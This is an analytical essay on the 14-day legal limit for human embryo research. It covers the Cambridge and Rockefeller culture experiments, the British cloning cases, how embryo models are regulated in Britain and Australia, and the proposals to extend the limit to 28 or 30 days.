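The Cambridge experiments were done under three HFEA licences, held by the University of Cambridge, King's College London and the Crick Institute. The Crick's licence, R0162, covered the project to which Kathy Niakan, a co-author of the paper, had just added gene editing. Anyone who had kept an embryo for another two days would have risked prison and endangered three research programmes. Yet Shahbazi and colleagues explained their stopping point by an "internationally recognized ethical limit" and mentioned the 1990 Act only in their ethics approval statement.

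No statute applied at Rockefeller. The university's ethics board approved the work, and a separate committee that oversees stem cell research decided it did not need to review the project because the team was not using stem cells. A private foundation and the university funded the project. Deglincerti and colleagues stopped on day 14 "in accordance with internationally recognized bioethical guidelines". They cited guidelines from the US National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which are not legally binding.

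Only the Cambridge group faced prison for continuing, but both groups stopped within about a day of each other and gave the same reason. This is weak evidence that custom works as well as law, because the Rockefeller embryos were too disorganised to interpret by day 14 and the team would have learned little by continuing. The Cambridge group had more reason to continue, since at least some of its embryos were still growing and it hoped to see the streak form next, and nobody knows what it would have done without the law.

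### Rules in other countries

The table is based on a rough comparison of national rules published by the World Stem Cell Summit, a conference on regenerative medicine. The limits in the second row take different forms, and the penalties vary.

| National rule | Examples | What would stop an experiment at day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No research on human embryos | Germany, Austria | The law, before the experiment began |
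| An official 14-day limit | Britain, China, Japan, Australia, Canada | The authorities, including the criminal courts in Britain |
| Guidelines but no national law | United States, Israel | University committees, journals and funders |

The United States is the most informative case because it has many capable laboratories and no national limit. The federal government, the main funder of American biology, does not fund research on human embryos. This restricts how many teams can do the research, but does not affect how long a privately funded team keeps an embryo.

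In 2025 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that its literature reviews had found no study of human embryos past day 14, even from places where such work might be legal. The review of British research covered publications since 1990. The international review covered only a sample of papers published since 2017, so it could have missed a study, though other embryologists would almost certainly have noticed one.

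### Why nobody has published a longer experiment

Scowcroft concludes that nobody has cultured embryos for longer "as much for technical as for ethical or legal reasons". The Progress Educational Trust (PET) reported in 2016 that older embryos need an unknown mixture of hormones and nutrients from the mother. Most embryos in the New York and gel experiments failed well before day 14. Embryos at later stages would probably also need a substitute for the placenta and umbilical cord.

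But technical problems explain the lack of good results better than the lack of any attempt. Leaving a disorganised embryo in its dish for one more day takes no new technique. If they were the only obstacle, somebody should by now have described embryos that lasted until day 15 or 16 and then failed, just as Deglincerti and colleagues described the failures on day 14. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the argument isn't conclusive. Still, it is suspicious that researchers cultured monkey embryos past this age in 2019, while published work on human embryos stops so close to the 14-day limit in the guidelines.

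Journals and funders could account for that. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Crick, told Scowcroft that guidelines on embryo models grown from stem cells "have no teeth in law", but that scientists want their peers' respect and that journals and funders can insist on compliance. The same reasoning applies to the 14-day limit in America. It also means the published record cannot show every breach, because a scientist who has grown an embryo past 14 days has reason not to report it if journals refuse such papers.

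This pressure should have eased since 2021, when the ISSCR stopped listing longer culture among the experiments it forbids outright. Funders and researchers around the world follow its guidelines. Five years later, nobody seems to have published such an experiment from a country without a legal limit. This is some evidence that the main obstacle is technical difficulty rather than journals, though a university committee might still refuse permission.

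Respect for the rule is the hardest explanation to test, because a scientist who believes in the limit and one who only wants to be published would behave the same way. Most likely, the rule explains why teams stopped on day 13 or 14 rather than a few days later, and the poor condition of the embryos explains why so few people who could legally continue have wanted to. If a country raised its limit, the number of papers on embryos in their third week over the next few years would help to show whether the rule or the embryos' condition had been the main obstacle. Many such papers would suggest that the rule had been holding scientists back.

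### Whether the rule ever restricted anyone

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, thinks people have given the 14-day rule too much credit. Her comments appear in *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the Science Media Centre's December 2026 collection of responses for journalists. She argues that embryos died after a few days anyway when Britain agreed the limit, so the rule had "little if any effect in restricting scientists' freedom", and that scientists started asking for more time once longer culture began to seem possible. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

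She is right about the years from 1990 to 2016. A limit can restrict research before anyone reaches it, since there is little point in developing a method you aren't allowed to use, but Morris's history suggests that this effect was small. The breakthrough came from people trying to answer a question about mice, which had no 14-day limit, and they tried the method on human embryos soon after it worked. They still had a good reason to try it under the limit, because there was plenty to study between day 7 and day 14.

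The timing of the calls for change also supports her. *Nature* published the Rockefeller paper alongside a commentary asking for a reappraisal of the limit. Amy Wilkerson, who worked at Rockefeller, wrote the commentary with two others. Eight months later Morris wrote that there was now a strong argument for an extension. But Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge group, said she was not calling for a change in the law, according to a commentary on PET's website.

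However, Smajdor's argument does not show that the scientists lacked any moral commitment to the rule. People can obey a law while campaigning to change it, and the Cambridge group ended its experiment even though it would have learned more by continuing. If the limit had been purely symbolic, it would have been abandoned or broken once it began to hold back research. So far as anyone knows, neither has happened in Britain.

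### The slack years and the decade since

For about 26 years, researchers could not culture embryos long enough to reach the limit, so a clean record from that period doesn't show whether they would have obeyed it. The delay did let Parliament set the limit before anyone's career depended on going past it, and it gave the HFEA 25 years to build up its licensing and inspection before an embryo came near it. Naomi Moris, who studies embryo models at the Crick, told Scowcroft that the limit "stopped the clock before you have to worry".

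The gap between the published record for embryo culture and the limit also closed abruptly, when the record went from nine days to 13 or 14 on a single day in May 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held its first workshop on the subject seven months later, after the limit had begun to constrain research. A regulator that watched only human embryo research would have had little warning, but one that also followed mouse research could have seen the method coming from 2012, and certainly from 2014.

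The decade since 2016 provides some evidence that researchers obey the 14-day rule, but not much, because only a few teams have come close to the limit. Suppose three teams did, and each had a one in three chance of continuing past it. There would still be about a 30% chance that all three stopped. The evidence is better for Britain than for countries that have only guidelines, because the Cambridge group had a reason to continue and a law against it.

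Scientists had praised the limit while it did not restrict their work, but some began to question it in the same issue of *Nature* that reported embryos reaching it. Parliament has still left the limit unchanged for ten years. Much of that stability may be due to the state of the embryos, which at 15 days have so far been too abnormal to be worth risking prison for. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* records that the workshop in December 2016 found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer culture. As culture methods improve, older embryos will become more valuable to researchers, who will be more tempted to keep them past the limit.

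## Embryo models and other work the definition did not cover

The 14-day limit applies only to what the law counts as an embryo. Three times since 1990, scientists have made or planned to make something very like an embryo that the legal definition seemed to exclude. Nobody broke the rule by doing this, because it was unclear whether the rule applied.

### Cloning and the word "fertilisation"

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", which covered every human embryo anyone then knew how to make. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by nuclear transfer. They removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with one from an adult sheep's cell, and made the egg start dividing. The technique uses no sperm, so fertilisation never happens.

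Parliament tried to ban cloning in the 1990 Act, which prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. Dolly's creators used a different method, putting the nucleus into an egg.

The government believed that the HFEA could license research on cloned embryos, and relied on this when it widened the list of research purposes in January 2001. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged the new regulations in court. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane ruled on 15 November 2001 that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act, because the definition required fertilisation.

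Klotzko pointed out in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that the ruling removed both the legal basis for licensing cloning research and the means of preventing anyone from cloning a baby. It was an odd victory for opponents of embryo research, since it left cloned embryos with no legal protection. Presumably the opponents hoped to force Parliament to debate cloning openly.

The government appealed and rushed a bill through Parliament. It received royal assent on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling, according to the Department of Health's official notes to the law, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). The Act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, but it did not regulate cloned embryos in the laboratory. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned Crane's decision on 18 January 2002, a health minister told the Commons (Hansard, 2002). In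 the nine weeks between the two rulings, a scientist could apparently have made a cloned human embryo without a licence and kept it for as long as it survived, though nobody is known to have tried.

The case then went to the House of Lords, at that time Britain's highest court. The ICLR's law report, *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), shows that the judges had to decide whether a cloned embryo fell within the definition and, if so, whether the old ban on replacing nuclei applied to it. On 13 March 2003 they ruled that the definition covered it but the ban did not, so the HFEA could license the research.

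In *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham said the court's task was "to give effect to Parliament's purpose". Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make them. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking", which means applying its words to present conditions.

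Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* describes a "huge sigh of relief" among legislators and scientists, and calls the case an important precedent for situations where science has overtaken the law. But the precedent is limited, because the judges adopted a test from an earlier case under which a court asks whether a new thing falls "within the same genus of facts" as those Parliament had in mind. If the new thing is "different in kind or dimension", courts should be less willing to stretch the words to cover it. Scientists who face prison for guessing wrong would want a clearer answer than this test gives. In the cloning case, that answer came 16 months after the first ruling.

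In 2008, Parliament removed the reference to fertilisation from the legal definition of an embryo. The term now means "a live human embryo" and includes an egg undergoing any process that could produce one. This definition covers cloning but is circular, because it doesn't specify what makes something an embryo.

### Animal eggs and the power to extend the definition

Cloning uses many human eggs, which women donate through an invasive procedure. Some British researchers therefore proposed putting human nuclei into cow eggs. Almost all the DNA in the embryo would be human, but a little cow DNA would remain in its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The 1990 Act did not make clear whether such an embryo counted as human. The HFEA had to decide that it did before it could license the projects at King's College London and Newcastle in January 2008.

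The 2008 Act settled the matter by creating a separate category, the "human admixed embryo", and listing five kinds. Four are defined mainly by how the embryo is made, such as by putting a human nucleus into an animal egg or adding animal cells to a human embryo. The fifth covers any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, provided the animal DNA does not predominate. Parliament needed this last kind because scientists might invent another method. But it leaves out a mouse embryo with a few human genes, and the law treats work on such an embryo as animal research even if those genes affect something people care about, such as the brain.

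Parliament also gave ministers the power to extend the definition of an embryo by regulation if they think it "necessary or desirable" in the light of developments in science or medicine. They cannot extend it to anything that contains animal DNA. If they added a new structure to the definition, the rest of the Act would automatically apply to it, including the 14-day limit, even if that limit suited the structure badly.

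Interest in the mixed embryos soon faded. In 2007 scientists had learned to turn human skin cells into stem cells without using eggs or embryos. Researchers now use stem cells of this kind to make embryo models.

### What embryo models are made of

Embryo models start from pluripotent stem cells, which can become any kind of cell in the body. Some of these cells come from laboratory lines that scientists derived from embryos, and others are reprogrammed adult cells. Researchers place the cells together and add chemicals that push them towards particular types. Under the right conditions, the cells arrange themselves into a structure that resembles part or all of an embryo.

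The models vary greatly. The table draws on descriptions from *Beyond integration*, a review of the field by Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026).

| Model | What it resembles | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blastoid | The blastocyst, at 5 to 7 days | Versions of all the blastocyst's cell types | The proven ability to implant fully and keep developing |
| Gastruloid | The embryo during gastrulation | The three layers that form the body | The placenta and other supporting tissues |
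| Axioloid | The segments that become the spine | Cells from one of the three layers | Everything else |
| Peri-gastruloid | The embryo during and just after gastrulation | A primitive streak, a yolk sac and the first signs of organs | Placental tissue |

In 2023 two groups came closer to modelling a whole embryo after implantation. Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel started with unmodified stem cells taken from embryos. It treated separate batches so that some would form the body and others the supporting tissues, then mixed them. Most of the resulting clumps failed, but a few developed a flat disc of two cell layers, an amniotic cavity, a yolk sac and an outer layer resembling the early placenta. After eight days in culture they looked like embryos about 14 days old. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's Cambridge group, which had kept real embryos alive until day 13, instead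 engineered some of the stem cells to switch on genes that turn them into supporting tissue.

Neither group's models had a brain or a beating heart. Luijkx and colleagues report that both groups' models contained the cells that form the body and the two main types of supporting cell. But they report that no embryo model, human or animal, has survived for long, implanted fully or kept developing in an organised way. Researchers have put animal embryo models into animals' uteruses, but none has produced offspring.

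None of four leading methods of making blastoids, which are among the simpler models, exactly copied a natural blastocyst. *Why lab-grown human embryo models are not yet the real thing* (Freethinkers International, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Sydney checked the methods against a reference map they built from more than 14,000 individual cells of human embryos. Some methods reproduced the three main cell types fairly well, while others missed some types or produced cells that matched no known stage of development.

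Scientists still find the models useful because they can make thousands at a time, from genetically identical cells, and alter the genes at will. They can also study stages that the law bars them from studying in real embryos.

### Why 14 days means little for a model

The 14-day rule works because every ordinary embryo starts at fertilisation and develops at roughly the same pace. Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice* (2024), a voluntary British code for research on embryo models, explains why neither is true of models. Researchers build them to begin at different stages, so two models started on the same day may correspond to embryos of quite different ages. Some develop faster than others, and some skip stages or go through them in a different order.

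If ministers declared Hanna's models to be embryos, the Act's 14 days would run from the day somebody began creating them. The models look like 14-day embryos after eight days, so the rule would allow another six, by which time a model that kept to an embryo's pace would resemble a 20-day embryo. The mismatch is greater for gastruloids, which can form the three body layers after about three days in culture, whereas an embryo only begins to form them at about day 14.

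The Act's other test, the appearance of the primitive streak, would stop some of these experiments in time. But a model may never form a proper streak, or may form something like one without most of the surrounding embryo. An inspector could still check how long a laboratory had kept a model, but could not tell from that what the laboratory had made.

### Where British law leaves them

No British statute mentions embryo models. The legal appendix to Cambridge Reproduction's code concludes that the courts would probably not count current models as embryos, so scientists need no HFEA licence and the 14-day limit does not apply. The judges in the cloning case gave different reasons for their decision, so the case offers no firm answer. Lord Millett stressed that an embryo can become a fetus and eventually a child, which no existing model seems able to do. Most of the other judges looked at what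 Parliament had been trying to regulate. A future court could follow them by comparing a model with the things the Act already covers.

Other laws apply to the cells. Researchers need a donor's consent to turn skin cells into a new stem cell line, and a national committee oversees the use of lines that come from embryos. But the Human Tissue Act does not require a licence to use an existing line made from skin cells.

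The same appendix identifies a more alarming gap in the 1990 Act, which bans putting anything but a "permitted embryo" into a woman. Breaking this ban is one of the most serious crimes in embryo law, but if a model is not an embryo, the ban does not strictly cover it, even though a model is the thing most likely to harm the woman. Somebody who tried it might commit another offence, such as battery, or face a claim for negligence.

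### A voluntary code and its missing committee

Cambridge Reproduction, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, wrote the code with the Progress Educational Trust. Kathy Niakan, who had obtained the HFEA's gene-editing licence, led the project. A working group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists met 27 times. The group consulted members of the public, who generally supported oversight and some kind of limit. Some worried that a model might feel pain, and others worried about models with a heartbeat or a spinal cord.

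The code covers every human embryo model, however simple. A team must explain why its model needs to be as complex as it is and name a step that will end the experiment, such as adding a chemical that fixes the cells. An oversight committee then sets a maximum culture time for that project, no longer than the experiment needs. The code also prohibits putting a human model into a person or an animal and growing one to viability outside the body.

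The working group decided against a single limit for all models, mainly because a limit to prevent pain would have no effect yet. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thinks pain is unlikely before 28 weeks of pregnancy, and no model comes close to that stage. The group called its choice a possible "holding position", and noted that Parliament has an authority to impose prohibitions that the writers of a code lack.

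This arrangement depends on a committee to set the limits. In 2025 Sandy Starr, deputy director of the Progress Educational Trust, still described setting up the committee and a register of projects as "the next step", in the trust's *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*. As of late 2026, no such committee appears to have published a decision.

The Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985, which also had no legal powers, was running within about a year of the Warnock report, when researchers were trying to avoid a ban. People who work on embryo models face no comparable threat. Funders and journals could make university researchers follow the code, but a company that paid for its own experiments and kept the results secret could ignore it.

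Embryo models remain outside the 1990 Act, and the HFEA does not license them. Ministers do not appear to have used their power to extend the definition. They also left the HFEA's proposed reforms out of their legislative programme in May 2026, so a law on models does not seem likely soon. Peter Thompson of the HFEA commented on an early draft of the code, but according to the code, commenting did not mean endorsing it.

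### Whether a perfect model would be an embryo

In November 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed moving from the voluntary code to a permanent legal scheme. Its report *Human stem cell-based embryo models* sets out three stages: make the code work, strengthen regulatory control, and settle how the law should treat models. The council also called for legislation to distinguish models from embryos and enforce "red lines", including a ban on transferring a model into a person or an animal.

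The two British proposals disagree about how the law should treat a model that closely matches an embryo. Under Cambridge Reproduction's code, a model that scientists judged very likely to be able to develop fully in a uterus would count as an embryo, and the 1990 Act would govern it. The Nuffield Council would keep models and embryos legally distinct even if no test could tell them apart, because people make them in different ways and for different reasons, and because separate rules could fit models better.

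Sakr (2026), in *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences*, objects to this kind of separation. If a model has the organised development that makes an embryo matter, he argues, it matters equally, whatever its origin. This is convincing for anyone who thinks an embryo's moral status comes from its own features. The Nuffield Council's position is easier to defend on administrative grounds. Parliament can put two similar things under different rules, as it does with human and animal research, but it would need a good reason to imprison one scientist and not another when nobody could tell their experiments apart.

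### Replacing one limit with several questions

In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) had tried to sort embryo models by their parts. A model was "integrated" if it had the supporting tissues that might let it develop further, and "non-integrated" if it did not. Integrated models needed specialised oversight. Non-integrated models had to be reported to a local oversight body, which could decide that no further review was necessary, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Are human embryo models embryos?*

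The ISSCR dropped both terms in 2025, four years after introducing them. Scientists had found that some models without supposedly essential tissues could still form complex structures, so a missing tissue did not guarantee that a model would stop developing early. The ISSCR now wants every three-dimensional model to have a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It forbids transferring any model to a uterus or growing one to potential viability outside a uterus.

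Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics*, a comment piece, argues that judging embryo models by their complexity only hides the old question. Complexity matters because a complex model might develop morally important features, so a committee that asks about complexity still has to ask whether the model could develop them. The piece also objects that reviewing each case separately, without shared standards, leaves too much to the judgement of individual committees.

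Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, try to supply those standards. They want committees to consider five features:

- the stage of development the model will reach
- how many organ systems it has and how far they work together
- whether it could develop into a fetus
- whether it could form working circuits of neurons
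- whether it has features likely to trouble the public, such as a face or fingers

A team would propose its own endpoint, which could be the appearance of a particular cell type rather than a number of days, and would explain how often it would check whether the model had reached it. Moris and colleagues also want researchers to choose, from the models that can answer their question, the one with the fewest worrying features. For neural circuits, they recommend that a team stop well short of anything that might feel pain, as a precaution, unless it has very strong reasons not to.

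They say explicitly that no single feature should decide whether an experiment goes ahead. This makes the framework flexible, but an inspector has nothing to check until a committee has turned it into a limit for a particular project. Two committees could also set different limits for the same experiment. Moris and colleagues suggest that committees share their decisions. In Progress Educational Trust's *Developing an international framework for stem-cell-based embryo models*, an international group of researchers goes further and proposes an open register. After many decisions, a register might produce something like case law.

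In *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues prefer fixed limits, based on the principle that no model should ever become able to feel. Ordinary projects would stop when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that become vertebrae and muscle. An embryo reaches this stage at about day 28. With stricter oversight, a project could continue to the equivalent of day 56, which they consider safely short of sentience.

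Somites are visible and countable, so this comes closer to a bright line. It works best for models that resemble a whole embryo. A model engineered to grow brain tissue without a neural tube, somites or limbs might never reach the first limit, and a committee would have to rely on the general principle about sentience.

### Australia's decision to license some models

Australia did not need a new law because its legislators had written a broader definition. Its Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 covers fertilised eggs and anything produced by another process that starts "organised development" and has the potential to reach the primitive streak stage.

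A team at Monash University in Australia turned skin cells into blastoids, which it called iBlastoids. It contacted the regulator, a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), in June 2020, and agreed the next month to stop making them while the committee considered the matter. In October the committee decided that iBlastoids were embryos, according to the NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023). The team did not receive a licence until October 2022, more than two years after it first contacted the committee, partly because the committee had to write a new application form.

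The NHMRC (2026) told Parliament that the licence authorises 117,010 iBlastoids and that the team had made 37,017 by the end of February 2026. By contrast, a licensed Australian project on embryos left over from IVF had used six. British inspection relies partly on embryos being scarce, but a laboratory with a stem cell line can make as many models as it likes.

The NHMRC also adapted the 14-day limit. Models may develop only to the stage an ordinary embryo reaches at 14 days, judged by their form and gene activity rather than by counting days. This removes the need for a start date, which models lack, but it brings back the expert disputes that the Warnock committee wanted to avoid. A team with thousands of similar models can at least destroy some to find out how far the rest have developed.

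In 2023 the committee considered a gastruloid of the kind that Moris had developed, and decided that it was not an embryo because it lacked some of the supporting tissues. The result is strange, because a blastoid needs a licence though it resembles an embryo less than a week old, while a gastruloid needs none though it has the three body layers that form after the primitive streak appears. The committee defended its reading partly because it lets useful research continue where no sentience is in prospect, which is reasonable. But it also means that a model can fall outside the 14-day rule because it resembles only part of an embryo, even if that embryo would be past day 14.

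### Made how, containing what, able to become what

These laws and guidelines use three main ways of deciding what to regulate. One is to define an embryo by how it was made, as the British Act of 1990 did and Swedish law still does. The Swedish law covers eggs that scientists have fertilised or used for nuclear transfer. Scientists always know whether they have done these things, so the definition is easy to apply. But it doesn't cover new methods, and scientists may choose those methods because they are unregulated.

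A model's contents are harder to disguise. A scientist can look for the cells that form a placenta, whether they came from an egg or from skin. But a team can escape the rule by leaving out one component, as with the gastruloid, while the rest of the model keeps developing. The team might also replace the missing part with a machine or a nutrient fluid. Moris and colleagues would close this loophole by treating a model as though it already had anything the researchers intended to supply from outside. An inspector would then have to judge the whole experiment, not only what was in the dish.

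Defining an embryo by what it could become seems closest to why many people care about embryos. Dutch law uses this approach and covers any cell or cluster of cells with the potential to develop into a human being. But the only conclusive test of an embryo model's potential would be to put it into a uterus, which almost everyone agrees nobody should do. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* makes the general point that we know a great deal about the potential of a human embryo and very little about that of a newly built model.

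It is also unclear what potential means. Luijkx and colleagues distinguish three senses, and each causes trouble for a regulator:

- If potential means that birth is possible in the actual circumstances, an embryo kept in a dish until it is too late to implant has none, and would lose its protection at exactly the age when the 14-day rule begins to matter.
- If it means that birth is likely, many real embryos do badly. Even among women under 35, only 54.5% of transfers of a single IVF embryo led to a live birth in the figures that Luijkx and colleagues cite.
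- If it means an inner disposition to develop, which an embryo has whether or not it ever gets the chance, no laboratory measurement can settle who is right about it.

A team could also deliberately remove a model's potential by disabling a gene needed for later development. The model might be identical to an embryo until that gene was due to switch on. Moris and colleagues warn that such "kill switches" avoid one moral concern but may raise others, because the team has suppressed a capacity the model would otherwise have.

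Of the three, contents seem the best basis for deciding who must apply for permission, because an inspector can check them and they do not depend on the method. The definition should be wide enough that researchers cannot avoid applying by leaving out one tissue. That will catch some harmless models, but the burden is small if a simple project needs only a short form and a quick reply. It is much larger if every project needs a full licence that takes two years to obtain. A separate rule, based on the stage a model has reached, can determine when the work must stop.

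The usual definition of a brain emulation has the same weakness as the original definition of an embryo, because it depends on how the model is made, in this case from a detailed scan of a particular brain. A law using that definition might not cover a model built from scans of several brains, or a similar network grown from general rules about how neurons connect, even if it were just as capable of suffering.

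## Whether to move the limit, and to where

The experts who met at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in December 2016 saw no urgent reason to change the 14-day limit, although according to the Nuffield Foundation they accepted that culturing embryos for longer could eventually bring significant benefits. On 8 December 2026, the Council recommended a maximum of 30 days. By then, official advisers in several countries had proposed 28 days.

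### How 28 days became the usual proposal

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) stopped prohibiting the growth of human embryos in culture beyond 14 days. Under its revised guidelines, a specialised committee can approve such work if local law allows it, there is "broad public support" and the team uses as few embryos as possible. The ISSCR did not suggest a new limit.

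In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit for both embryos and embryo models, with a national committee approving each project that went past day 14. A paper by the HFEA (2024) reports that the government then changed and the new one had not acted on the advice. Sweden's medical ethics council asked its government in April 2024 to look into a longer limit. A month later, nine of the 15 members of Norway's biotechnology advisory board supported a 28-day limit, with later exceptions in special cases. Five members wanted to keep the 14-day limit, but three of them would have allowed exceptions up to day 28. In total, 12 of the 15 were willing to let scientists study at least some embryos in weeks three and four.

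A 28-day limit was not a new idea in Britain either. The HFEA's paper notes that when Parliament discussed embryo research in 1988, members heard that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested it. The college had earlier told the Warnock committee that 17 days might be right.

In October 2024 the HFEA consulted its scientific advisory committee, which saw a case for a longer limit but did not agree on a figure. The HFEA's 14 members, nine of them lay people, made their decision the following month. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record "a clear majority" for changing the law, with a fixed maximum of 28 days. A team would have to apply for a specific period beyond 14 days and would get only the minimum its research needed.

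The HFEA can only advise, because changing the limit needs a new Act. In July 2025 a health minister, Karin Smyth, said in a written answer on fertility law that ministers had met the HFEA's chair and that the government was considering the regulator's priorities (Parallel Parliament, *Fertility*, 2025). Ten months later the government left reform of the 1990 Act out of its legislative programme.

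### What the Nuffield Council proposed

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its conclusions in *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule on human embryo research*, after a working group led by Sarah Devaney, a professor of healthcare law at Manchester, had spent more than a year on the subject. In a briefing six months before publication, the Council had said it aimed to map the options for government, not to advocate a particular outcome. It did eventually recommend one, judging a longer limit ethically justified because the research could reduce suffering, for example through more successful IVF, fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of developmental conditions.

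Under the proposal, Parliament would set a maximum of 30 days. A team wanting to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for its project, and the HFEA would approve that limit, monitor it and enforce it as a condition of the licence. A team studying how the embryo's three layers form might be allowed 20 days, for instance, while only a team with a question about the fourth week would get the full 30. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also expects the research to benefit the public and wants oversight to remain as strong as it is now. As of early December 2026, the government had not committed to any change.

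Parts of the proposal would be difficult to write into law. If the HFEA licensed a project to 21 days and the team kept an embryo until day 24, the team would have broken its licence without reaching the 30-day maximum. Parliament would have to decide whether this was a serious crime, like keeping an embryo past 14 days today, or mainly a matter for the regulator. The HFEA already complains that its sanctions are too blunt, so a project limit enforced only by those sanctions would be weaker than the present rule.

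To extend the limit to 30 days, Parliament would have to change the law's reference to the primitive streak as well as the number of days. Otherwise, a team would still have to stop when the streak appeared, usually at about day 14. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024), the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said when he announced the 28-day recommendation that Parliament would have to change or remove this reference.

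### Why 30 days and not 28

The Council chose 30 days to give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube closes and how the first organs form. When the tube fails to close properly, a child can be born with spina bifida or without much of the brain. The tube normally closes at about day 28, so a 28-day limit would stop many experiments just as the closure they were designed to study was finishing.

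The law's day count runs one ahead of the embryologists', which makes the difference larger. If Parliament kept that count, a 28-day limit would end on the embryologists' day 27, probably before the neural tube had closed. A 30-day limit would end on their day 29, leaving about a day to spare, but embryos in a dish may well develop more slowly than embryos in the body.

Going slightly past day 28 would also have a scientific advantage. Members of the HFEA's advisory committee pointed out that some tissue from miscarriages and terminations is available after that age. If embryos could be cultured into that period, researchers could compare the oldest ones with natural embryos to find out whether culture had distorted them.

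The extra two days would make it harder, though, to pair the date with a biological limit. The present Act uses the primitive streak to catch embryos that develop unusually fast. HFEA advisers noted that day 28 also has a clear biological marker, presumably the closing of the neural tube, although nobody knows whether it would appear normally in a dish. A 28-day law could use that marker as a second test. Because a 30-day limit is meant to let scientists watch the tube close, Parliament would have to find a later sign or rely on the date alone.

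A British limit of 30 days would also differ from the 28 that Dutch and Norwegian advisers want. This would matter little in Britain, where the law would be clear, but in the United States the 14-day limit depends on universities, journals and funders all using the same number. If some countries allowed 14 days, others 28 and Britain 30, an American committee would find it harder to tell a scientist that any one of these was the accepted limit.

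### An unseen fortnight and an unfinished week

Supporters of a longer limit call the period from day 14 to day 28 the "black box" of human development. Scientists can culture embryos up to day 14 and obtain tissue after day 28, but have very little human material from the days between. The HFEA says in its paper that many miscarriages happen and many congenital conditions begin in this period. Its advisers added that the placenta also starts to form early, so the research might help explain pre-eclampsia, stillbirth and poor growth much later in pregnancy. They also thought the research could test the safety of techniques already in use, such as mitochondrial donation.

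One member of the advisory committee thought it was too soon to reopen the question, because scientists could still learn a lot from younger embryos and from animals, including monkeys. Most discoveries from embryo research have come from the first seven days, and few teams have worked on the second week. Growing embryos in the lab also remains unreliable. Researchers have found most of the expected cell types in embryos grown to day 12 or 13, but the cells were not always clustered as they are in the body. An embryo that is already developing abnormally by day 12 is unlikely to show how a healthy one behaves on day 20.

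The Nuffield Council's June briefing is more optimistic. It says that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not because of any technical constraint. This is true of embryos still growing well on day 13, but the published experiments produced very few of them.

The Progress Educational Trust, which campaigned for the change, argues that a longer limit would also help research on the second week. It says the present limit discourages projects that approach day 14, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for them. A longer limit could also help scientifically, because the best test of whether a 13-day embryo is healthy is whether it forms a proper streak and three layers over the following days, and British researchers are not allowed to grow it that long. For now, a team trying to improve its methods can only compare its embryos with natural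 ones of the same age, and hardly any are available.

This argument supports a limit of perhaps 18 or 20 days better than one of 30, because a few extra days would be enough to check whether the second week had gone well. The case for watching the neural tube close is separate, and depends on culture methods that don't yet exist for human embryos. But if Parliament waited for those methods, preparing and debating a bill might then delay the research for years. The HFEA made its recommendation more than two years ago, and there is still no bill.

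### Whether embryo models could replace embryos

Scientists can study weeks three and four of development with embryo models, which Britain's 14-day limit does not cover. If these models were good enough, nobody would need to culture real embryos for longer. In 2023, France's advisory body on biomedicine opposed any extension for real embryos for this reason, and supported work on some embryo models up to the equivalent of 28 days. The Dutch advisers wanted a 28-day limit for both.

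The difficulty with the French position is that researchers have to check whether the models are accurate. A model that looks like a 20-day embryo might be missing a type of cell, or might have produced the right cells in the wrong order. Researchers can compare models of the first week with large numbers of real embryos, and models of the fifth week with tissue from miscarriages or terminations. For the period in between, they have only a few old specimens and some data from monkeys. The HFEA's advisers therefore saw real embryos as the way to check the models, which might later replace the embryos.

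But a cultured embryo may itself be abnormal. If a model and a cultured embryo matched on day 20, the model might be accurate, or both might have gone wrong in the same way because they grew in similar dishes. If they differed, researchers would not know which to trust. Studying monkeys could partly solve this problem, since scientists can compare monkey embryos grown in a dish with ones taken from pregnant animals and learn which features culture tends to distort. Even so, researchers would learn more about the culture method than about pregnancy from the first longer experiments on human embryos.

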